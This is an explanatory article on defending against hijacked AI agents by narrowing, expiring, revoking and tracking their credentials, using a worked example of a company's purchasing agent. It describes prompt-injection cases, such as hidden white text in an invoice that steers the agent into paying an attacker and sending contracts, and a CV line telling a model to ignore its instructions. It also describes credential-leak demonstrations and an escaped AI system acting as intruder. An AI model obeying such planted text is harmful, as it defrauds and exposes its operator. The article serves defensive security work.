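# Limiting, revoking and identifying AI agents' credentials as a defence against hijacked agents

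## What a hijacked agent holds and why its credentials matter

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. A user gives it a goal, and the agent works out which files to open, which services to call and in what order. It chooses many of these steps only while it is running, after it gets the results of earlier ones (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*), so nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

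Other computers act on an agent's requests because the requests carry credentials. A credential is any data that a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it, supplies these credentials. An intruder that takes over the agent, such as a criminal or another AI system that has escaped its developers' control, can use them too. The operator can try to limit what a hijacked agent can do by giving it little access in the first place, letting its credentials expire, revoking them, and keeping track of which agent holds which credentials.

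### A purchasing agent and its five credentials

Suppose a small company has a purchasing agent that reads incoming mail, files and pays supplier invoices, and runs a monthly cost forecast on rented computers. The agent holds five credentials for this work.

| Credential | What the agent does with it | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Reads and answers supplier mail | Read the company's correspondence and write to suppliers in its name |
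| File-storage key | Saves and fetches invoices and contracts | Copy, alter or delete them |
| Cloud role | Starts the forecasting job | Run other programs at the company's expense |
| Model-service key | Reaches the language model that the agent runs on | Use that model for other purposes, on the company's bill |
| Card token | Pays suppliers | Pay someone else |

A cloud role is a named set of permissions at a cloud provider, and software that takes on the role receives temporary keys. A card token is a value that a payment service accepts in place of a card number.

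An invoice arrives with a paragraph in white type on a white background. No one in the office sees the paragraph, but the agent reads it. According to the paragraph, the supplier has a new account, the invoice is urgent, and last year's contracts should go to a certain address. The agent pays the invoice and sends the contracts.

Security engineers already plan for a similar case. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, describes the whole lifecycle of an invoice-processing agent. In one of its failure scenarios, planted text causes an invoice agent with broad write access to financial systems to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments.

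### How planted text takes over an agent

The technique is called prompt injection. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any opened document as one stretch of text, and it predicts what text should come next. Nothing inside the model marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

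David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection to an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers largely stopped that attack by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the same way. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its rights for them.

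Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker's instruction sits in a document or web page. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between agent and user, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and replies from other programs as suitable places. For example, anyone can write to an address that receives invoices.

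Attack success rates vary widely between tests. The same survey cites two benchmarks on which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from the security firm Gray Swan AI, Meta and other institutions, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

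Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* relays Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, on a more general test by Gray Swan, a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's own benchmark built on long office tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

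The trend is real, but an operator cannot rely on it too heavily. Sending an invoice costs an attacker almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.5%, 200 invoices would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Many operators also run cheaper or older models than those at the top of these tables. People are also trying this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

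So it makes sense to assume that some planted instruction will eventually work, and to ask what the attacker then gets. David C proposes a blunt measure of this, the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The right-hand column of the table shows that worst case for the purchasing agent.

### How an agent gets a token

The mailbox token in the example comes from a procedure called OAuth, which much of the web uses to let one program act for a person on another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard. Before OAuth, someone who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site had to give the printing service her password. The printing service could then do anything she could, and to shut it out she had to change the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. OAuth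 gives the printing service its own credential instead.

Four parties take part. With the names that the standard uses in brackets, they are the user (resource owner), the agent (client), the issuer that grants tokens (authorization server) and the service that holds the mail (resource server). Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, describe the exchange in steps. For the purchasing agent it goes like this:

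1. The agent asks for access to the mailbox, and sends the office manager to the issuer to approve it.
2. The manager signs in at the issuer and agrees. Her password never reaches the agent.
3. The agent receives a temporary code that stands for her approval.
4. The agent presents this code to the issuer and proves that it is the program the code was meant for.
5. The issuer checks both and sends back an access token, usually good for a short time. It may add a refresh token, which typically lasts longer.
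6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to the mail service.
7. The mail service checks the token and hands over the mail.

When the access token expires, the mail service returns an error. The agent then sends the refresh token to the issuer, which replies with a new access token. The refresh token goes only to the issuer. The manager takes no part in the renewal, which is normally convenient, but it also means that a hijacked agent can keep renewing its access while she is asleep.

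The token also carries a scope, the list of actions and resources it permits, which the issuer fixes when it creates the token. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that the service only has to validate the token, rather than work out the user's permissions at every request. The disadvantage in a hijack is that the issuer set the scope before the invoice arrived, and nothing in steps 6 and 7 prompts anyone to reconsider it.

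Some credentials have less structure than this. The file-storage key and the model-service key in the example are fixed strings that someone generated once and pasted into the agent's settings. This is common practice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared keys of this kind and 21.9% for those that give agents their own identities.

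### Who is asking, and what is allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. The issuer authenticates the manager in step 2 and the agent in step 5, while the access token in step 6 represents an authorisation. Hardt and colleagues insist that OAuth is a protocol for authorisation only and caution against treating an access token as evidence of who the user is. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise keeps "who the agent is" separate from "what it can do", so that an operator can change an agent's permissions without giving it a new identity.

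Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorised to do with them. For example, the purchasing agent may have a tool for deleting files, but the storage service can still refuse the deletion if the agent's key does not cover it.

In the invoice example, every one of these checks passes. The request comes from the genuine agent, which has permission to send the email and make the payment. The problem is whose instructions the agent is following, which neither authentication nor authorisation checks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) similarly says that in indirect injection, planted text gains influence over the agent although its source has no authority to direct it. Otsuka and colleagues add that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do next. Stricter identity checks would therefore not have stopped the payment,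 though a narrower scope might have.

### Commandeered in place, or credentials copied

An intruder can use the credentials of an agent within its own environment, or steal them and use them elsewhere. The two cases call for different responses, and much confused advice about hijacked agents comes from failing to distinguish them.

An agent hijacked in place keeps running on its usual machine, and the mail service receives the usual token from the usual address, so the misuse is hard to spot. But the intruder can act only through the agent's tools, at the agent's pace, and only while the model keeps following the planted text. If the operator switches the agent off, its requests stop. The fraudulent payment in the example is this kind of hijacking.

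An intruder who copies a credential no longer needs the agent. Suppose the white text tells the agent to look up its file-storage key and include it in a reply to the supplier. The key is a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it, so the intruder can now use it from any computer, even if the operator switches off the agent. The agent's tools no longer limit the intruder either, so if the key opens folders that the agent never had reason to touch, the intruder can open them. One advantage for the operator is that the requests now come from an unfamiliar place. A token bound to its holder would be useless to the thief because it works only together with a secret key that stays with the agent, but it would not stop an intruder from using the token through the hijacked agent itself.

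Researchers have shown that an agent's credentials can be copied in practice. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one demonstration on several AI-powered browsers. *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (ClawBeat, 2026) summarises another, in which researchers at Zenity Labs got an agent on Amazon's cloud to give up its temporary credentials and then used them outside it. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries for the hijacking of an agent's goals and the abuse of leaked credentials.

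An agent can leak only what it can read. Some designs described by Zhou and Zhang leave the credentials with an intermediary, which carries out approved operations for the agent and never shows it a reusable secret. This removes the easiest way to copy the credentials. An intruder can still take over the agent and have it ask the intermediary for harmful operations that its permissions allow.

A single attack can also move from one case to the other, since the planted text may contain an instruction for the agent to send out its keys before it does anything else. An operator who finds a hijacked agent still running in its usual environment therefore can't assume that its credentials haven't been copied elsewhere.

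### The argument for cutting off credentials

The case for disarming an intruder through its credentials rests on four premises:

1. An intruder with no model of its own acts only through its hosts, the agents that it has taken over.
2. A host's credentials fix what it can do.
3. The operator can find and end these credentials before serious harm.
4. The intruder cannot replace them.

Revoking the agent's credentials leaves the intruder with no means to act if all four conditions hold. Otherwise, the operator may still limit the damage but can't count on stopping it.

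Premise 1 holds for an intruder that is little more than planted text, or for an AI system with no computers of its own. Such an intruder does all its reasoning inside the company's agent, at the company's expense. The model-service key matters more against it than the other four credentials, because the agent cannot produce another step without that key. The premise is false for a criminal at a keyboard, and for an AI system that already runs on its own machines. It can also become false during an attack if the intruder copies the model-service key, which gives it access to a model, or a cloud role, which gives it computers to run one on.

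*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the reasoning behind Premise 2: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." The premise fails when an action needs no credential. For example, an agent that can open public web pages can leak data by including it in the addresses it requests. The premise can also fail if a flaw in a service's software lets a request past the credential check, or if the agent finds credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as a password in an old email. The agent may also write a message that convinces a colleague to use their own credentials on its behalf.

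Premise 3 depends on the cut-off time, which runs from the hijack to the moment the last usable credential stops working. If four of the agent's five credentials stop working within a minute but the operator overlooks the file-storage key for a month, the cut-off time is a month. The premise is false if the operator does not notice the hijack, does not know which credentials the agent held, or relies on services that keep accepting revoked credentials. It can be false even if the operator acts quickly, because some harm, such as making a payment or copying a folder of contracts, takes only seconds.

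Premise 4 fails if the intruder can obtain new credentials faster than the operator revokes the old ones. An intruder who still has a valid refresh token can use it to get new access tokens. A cloud role with generous permissions may let its holder create more accounts and keys. Sending the same invoice to another company may also give the intruder another host. For the purchasing agent, the most likely source of new credentials is the mailbox. Many services let customers reset a lost password through an emailed link, so whoever reads the company's mail may be able to reopen accounts that the operator has just closed.

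## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Limits on an agent's permissions apply from the moment it is hijacked, before anyone has noticed the intruder or revoked anything, so they can stop even harm as quick as the fraudulent payment. Much of the value of Premise 2 also depends on these limits, because even if a host's credentials determine what it can do, that doesn't protect an operator whose agent holds credentials for everything.

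### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One, least privilege, is that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another, fail-safe defaults, is that the system should refuse every request unless it finds a permission for it, so a forgotten rule blocks some work instead of letting an intruder in.

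Recent evidence supports the second principle. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. A purchasing agent's rules should therefore name the accounts it may pay, since nobody can list all the accounts it shouldn't.

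*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what goes wrong when a program has more privilege than the person using it. Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, could run a compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

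Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to keep them separate. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but the operating system had no way to determine which authority applied and checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Similarly, a hijacked agent acts on a supplier's text with the company's authority, and the payment service checks only that authority.

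The compiler's permission applied to everything it did. Many systems work this way, keeping an access control list of the parties that may use each file or service and looking up whoever is asking. A capability, in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have each customer supply one for the output file. The compiler would then use the matching capability to write each kind of output. A customer could no longer make it write to the billing file just by naming that file, because opening a file would require a capability.

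Hardy's colleagues first tried to patch the old system. They added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

For the purchasing agent, a capability design would replace the card token with a new permission for each invoice, valid for one amount and one account. Planted text could still mention another account, but the agent would have no permission to pay into it. An OAuth token is also a kind of capability, but an agent that uses one broad token for all its mail will use it for planted instructions as well as the office manager's requests. In practice, the token then works like the compiler's standing permission.

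Capabilities help an agent less than they helped Hardy's compiler. The compiler was ordinary code that always used the statistics capability for statistics. In an agent, a language model picks which permission to use for what, and planted text can influence the choice, so the operator has to control which permissions the agent holds at any moment. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent, CapScope, that works this way. Software outside the model sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so text planted in the files can't raise it. The agent's helpers can receive only permissions under that ceiling.

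### How coarse most permissions are

OAuth scopes are the most common way to limit an agent on the web, but they are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but doesn't specify which transfer the user wants. The service therefore can't distinguish requests that serve the user's task from others the scope permits.

Some services divide access into narrower scopes than others. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 operations in Gmail's programming interface but only 10 scopes, compared with 247 operations and 84 scopes for Slack. A scope for reading mail generally covers password-reset messages as well as invoices, and the purchasing agent's mailbox was the most likely source of new credentials for an intruder. If the mail service has no narrower scope, the company can give suppliers a separate address that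 receives only invoices. This needs no new technology and removes one of the main threats to Premise 4.

Developers also request more permissions than their tools need. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found that six requested more permissions than their advertised tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and could change and delete mail although its interface described it as read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that was similarly excessive. The problem predates agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes.

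Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth standardised as RFC 9396, allows finer limits. It adds a field, `authorization_details`, in which a token can carry structured conditions such as a payee and a maximum amount. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using this field to describe concrete operations. In its example, an invoice agent may make a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

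The extra detail is useful only if the issuer knows these conditions when it creates the token and the payment service can interpret and enforce them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that these conditions, like scopes, don't depend on what the program has done since the token was issued.

### Working out what a task needs

Someone has to decide which permissions a task requires, and the office manager can't be expected to know the scopes of five services. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, does this with a calculation. The agent first submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

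minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one granted scope covers each planned operation.

Here x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the scope opens. Suppose a mail service has a reading scope that opens 20 operations, a sending scope that opens 3 and a full-access scope that opens 79. An agent that has to read an invoice and answer it could use either full access or the reading and sending scopes together. MiniScope would choose reading and sending because they open 23 operations in total, compared with 79 for full access.

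Choosing scopes is harder in real services because many operations are available through several scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access overall than choosing the scopes together.

Asking a language model to choose the scopes works less well. In tests on requests for ten real applications, Zhu and colleagues found that leading commercial models of 2025 picked the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. When the commercial models got it wrong, they mostly granted too much. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that the task needed and also granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling a model to be stricter would stop it from granting unneeded permissions but make it leave out more of the needed ones.

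There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published scope tables and notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their best solution is unique. For example, the purchasing agent might be able to fetch an invoice from either the mailbox or the file store. Either permission is enough and neither contains the other, so the operator has to judge which would do more damage if the agent were hijacked. Counting the operations in each scope is not enough to decide this, because a scope with one operation that moves money could do more damage than one with thirty that read a calendar.

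A greater weakness is that the plan comes from the agent. If planted text leads the agent to include deleting mail in its plan, MiniScope will correctly compute the smallest set of permissions for deleting mail. The user's protection is then the prompt asking her to approve the new permission. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that instead derives permissions from the user's request, down to the particular operation. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that users' requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

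### Checking each call and keeping the credential away

Permissions limit an agent only if some software outside the model checks them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are acceptable. If the agent has a refund tool, the toolkit passes on whatever amount and recipient the model supplies, provided they are in the right format.

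In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic had a simulated hijacked model try to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the change. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that learned from each refusal. These are small tests by the program's own author. An early version let through amounts whose value was "not a number", so the checks need testing too.

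When an agent's payments are checked against a list of approved recipients, the list has to come from a source the agent can't edit, as Mellafe Zuvic insists. Otherwise a hijacked agent could add the thief to the list, and the check would achieve nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates the risk with a failure scenario in which a hijacked invoice agent alters the supplier records.

A fixed list suits a purchasing agent, but a general assistant gets a different task every hour. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

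1. The rules at first allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Since this would allow more than before, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes a rule that permits messages to that name only. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect at once.
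4. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending mail, so Progent blocks the call. If the planted text also fools the model that writes the rules, its proposal to allow sending mail again needs approval.

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether new rules allow more than the old ones, and planted text can't override its result.

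Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two public benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. A simpler defence that removed whole tools did worse on both security and usefulness, because it did not check the values in each tool call.

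These figures come from tests in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They therefore mostly reflect how rarely the attacks fooled the model that wrote the rules, and are less informative about the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. The Progent results are strong evidence that narrow rules stop ordinary prompt injection, but weaker evidence that they would stop an intruder who writes text specifically to fool the rule-writing model when the user is careless.

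MiniScope also keeps the credentials away from the agent. The agent gets a session token that the mail service does not accept, and attaches it to each call. MiniScope checks the call against the granted permissions before adding the user's real credential and forwarding the request. SUDP, a design described in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, goes further by having the user approve a standard description of one operation. The custodian of the credentials then carries out only the operation that matches this description.

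A broker of this kind lets the operator cut the agent off in one place. It also becomes a more valuable target, because it holds every credential that the agents used to hold separately.

### Passing permissions to other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an agent can pass on all its permissions, only those for some actions and resources, or permissions that apply under stated conditions. It can also limit how many times the recipients may pass them on. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions shrink at each step and requires that they never grow.

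Muruaga gives an exact definition of shrinking. A scope has four parts: the resources R that an agent may touch, the types of action A that it may take, the classes of data D that it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not make. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a helper whose role has scope S₂, the helper gets

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A helper can use only the resources, actions and data that both its own scope and the appointing agent's scope allow, and it must observe the prohibitions in both. It can therefore never have more access than the agent that appointed it.

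OAuth handles delegation through token exchange (RFC 8693). An agent sends a token to the issuer and gets back another, which can record both the person behind the request and the agent acting for her. If that agent delegates further, the new token nests the earlier agent's name inside the later agent's entry. This record is valuable for an investigation, but Muruaga stresses that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the permissions passed along it. The issuer has to apply a separate rule to narrow them.

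Suppose the company has a second agent make its payments. The office manager asks the purchasing agent to handle the week's invoices, including invoice 4471 from a paper supplier for €1,840. The purchasing agent sends the issuer its own token, along with proof of the payment agent's identity and the permissions it is passing on. The payment agent then exchanges the token it receives for one that works at the payment service.

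| Field | Purchasing agent's token | Payment agent's token | Token for the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`: the person behind the request | Office manager | Office manager | Office manager |
| `act`: who acts for her | Purchasing agent | Payment agent, with the purchasing agent recorded inside | Payment agent, with the purchasing agent recorded inside |
| `scope`: types of action | Read invoices, make payments | Make payments | Make payments |
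| `authorization_details`: conditions | Approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per payment | €1,840 for invoice 4471, to the supplier's account on file | €1,840 for invoice 4471, to the supplier's account on file |
| `aud`: where the token works | Invoice store and issuer | Issuer | Payment service |

An intruder who takes over the payment agent gains little, because that agent can only pay one genuine invoice to its genuine recipient. If the white text takes over the purchasing agent, that agent will request a token for a payment to the intruder's account. The issuer will refuse if it checks the account against the supplier list. But the intruder can still request tokens for payments of up to €5,000 to any supplier on that list.

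The chain therefore protects the company best when the hijacked agent has few permissions, but the agent that opens the mail has the broadest ones. It would be safer to have a helper with no permission to pay anyone read the invoices and return only an amount, a supplier and an invoice number. Another agent, which never sees the original text, could then request the payments. The helper could still pass on false values, but there would be far less room for instructions.

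With token exchange, every narrowing requires a request to the issuer. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow alone. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a signature over the token's identifier, using a keyed hash function (HMAC), whose results nobody can work backwards from. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature with the old one as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
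s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payments only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice 4471 only")

The purchasing agent passes the identifier, the caveats and s₂ to the payment agent, but not s₁. The payment agent can use s₂ to add a third caveat, but it can't remove the second without s₁. A service that holds K recomputes the series, compares the result with the signature it received and checks that the request meets every caveat.

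Zhou and Zhang describe two such designs for agents. CAPMAS has a model choose the permissions that fit a task and puts them into macaroons, while AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls. In designs of this type, the cryptography prevents permissions from growing as they are delegated, but it can't ensure that the first grant was sensible. An agent that passes on a narrow macaroon also still has the wider one from which it was made.

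Agents in different organisations may have no common format for stating what an agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests that one agent could describe its limits to another in plain language, and that the receiving agent could translate them into its own rules. This is convenient when both parties are honest, but it is a weak defence against hijacking unless software outside the receiving agent enforces the translated rules.

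### Harm that stays within the limits

The intruder can also look for harm that the permissions allow. Suppose someone breaks into a real supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, or a real supplier adds a few hundred euros to an invoice. The payee is on the list, the amount is under €5,000, and the invoice passes every check described so far. Premise 2 is still true, because the credentials do determine what the agent can do, but they permit this harmful payment.

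Muruaga measured how much harm of this kind remains when a system carries the four-part scope along the chain and checks every action against it. One test used 510 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, all of which cause harm directly, for instance through an unwanted transaction. The system let 60.4% of them through because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

The remedy is to check the content of each action against something the intruder doesn't control. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the agent compares each invoice with a purchase order before it proposes a payment, which would catch invoices for goods that nobody ordered. But this requires a purchase order for every purchase, and a small company may prefer to accept an occasional loss.

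Two permissions that are harmless separately can do harm together. The purchasing agent is allowed to read contracts and send email, and the white text contained instructions to do both. Muruaga's system keeps a history of each session outside the model. Before each action, it checks whether the action would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential files and then writing to an outside address. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as copying a file to a shared folder and then sending it from there.

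To separate the effect of these limits from the model's own resistance to injection, Muruaga had the test software insert the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the hijack had already worked.

| Attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
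| Altering records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through one permitted action (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The 0% results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The history also covers only one session, so an intruder can have the agent read the contracts on Monday and send them in a new session on Tuesday. This was the only one of 24 adaptive attack variants that succeeded, and Muruaga lists it as a known limitation. Keeping the history for longer would block this attack, but after a few weeks almost every agent will have read something confidential, and a strict rule would then stop it from writing to anyone.

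The purchasing agent's job is to read company files and write to suppliers, a combination that Muruaga's system prohibits by default. The person who starts a session can lift the prohibition for that session by declaring that the task needs both actions. The purchasing agent would need this exemption for its ordinary work, so the prohibition would not stop an intruder who hijacked it during those sessions. It is better to define the actions more finely, so that the agent may read invoices and write to suppliers but may not write to anyone after opening a contract. This takes more work to set up, and somebody has to keep the categories current.

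Dividing work among several agents doesn't automatically solve the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that agents can pass data to one another and together do what none could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the permissions of all of a company's agents jointly, before they run, to find combinations that would allow this.

The limits also get in the way of legitimate work, which can tempt operators to switch them off. Muruaga ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent's completion rate for users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the purchasing agent's work, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with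 them.

### Broad tasks and tired users

Some agents, such as programming agents and general office assistants, need broad access to be useful because the files they will need can't be predicted in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) calls for authority that can change during a task, with more consequential changes being harder to make. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed.

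Agents often use more privilege than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, even though nobody had attacked them. Rashidi similarly reports that coding agents took harmless actions nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1%. An operator who sets an agent's permissions by watching which ones it uses will therefore grant more than it needs.

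An agent that needs more permissions has to ask a person, and people get tired of being asked. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with several types of user, and MiniScope had to ask for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on how cautious the user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" was asked a few questions at the start and none afterwards. By then the agent had every permission it had ever requested, so least privilege lasted about a week for that user.

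It makes more sense to save the questions for actions that nobody can undo. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends human review of high-risk changes and counts skipping it for the sake of speed as a common mistake. Muruaga's system decides when to ask with a score:

impact = w₁ · irreversibility + w₂ · reach of the damage + w₃ · sensitivity of the data

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the weights and the threshold. An action above the threshold needs a person's approval, which works only once and only for the exact action and values that the person saw. This prevents the agent from getting approval to pay one account and then paying another.

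A manager's approval is useful only to the extent that she can judge the payment. A screen that shows €1,840 and an account number gives her little information to judge it by, since she doesn't know the supplier's account number by heart. A warning that the account differs from the one used in the last twelve payments would help. The warning has to come from the payment records, because a hijacked agent can write a convincing explanation of why the account has changed.

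Budgets limit the damage when an approval goes wrong. Muruaga's system, for example, can cap the number of irreversible actions in a session, and actions by the agent's helpers count towards the cap. With ten payments per session and a limit of €5,000 each, a hijacked purchasing agent could lose at most €50,000 before the session ends. A company with forty invoices in a busy month would hit the same cap and have to raise it or start new sessions. Limits on the payment card itself work similarly and don't depend on the company's own software.

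Permissions also tend to accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. The manager may be right to give the agent access to the contracts folder for a renewal in March, but if nobody revokes that access, an intruder who takes over the agent in June can read the contracts. MiniScope discards permissions at the end of a session unless the user has made them permanent. PORTICO, a system in Rashidi's review, withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it.

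## Credentials that expire quickly or work only for their holder

When an agent's permissions are limited, an intruder can still do whatever the agent's work requires for as long as the credentials last. To shorten that time, the issuer sets an expiry date when it creates a token, and services refuse it after that date even if nobody has noticed a theft and revoked the token.

### What a shorter lifetime achieves

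An intruder who copies a token but cannot renew it can use it only for the rest of its lifetime, L. This is almost the whole of L if the theft comes just after the token was issued, and L/2 on average if the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's lifetime.

| Lifetime | Longest use after theft | Average use after theft | Most requests at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 30,000 |
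| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 360,000 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 778 million |
| No expiry | Until someone revokes it | No limit | No limit |

The rate in the last column comes from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which calculates that a 60-second delay in revocation allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls. A mail provider would probably block a small company's agent long before it reached that rate. But even one request per second adds up to 300 in five minutes, which may be enough to copy all the company's contracts.

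The L/2 average is also somewhat optimistic. An intruder who controls the agent can wait for it to renew its token, then copy the new one. Many programs also renew tokens before they expire. If the agent replaces each token halfway through its lifetime, a token stolen at a random moment has 3L/4 left on average.

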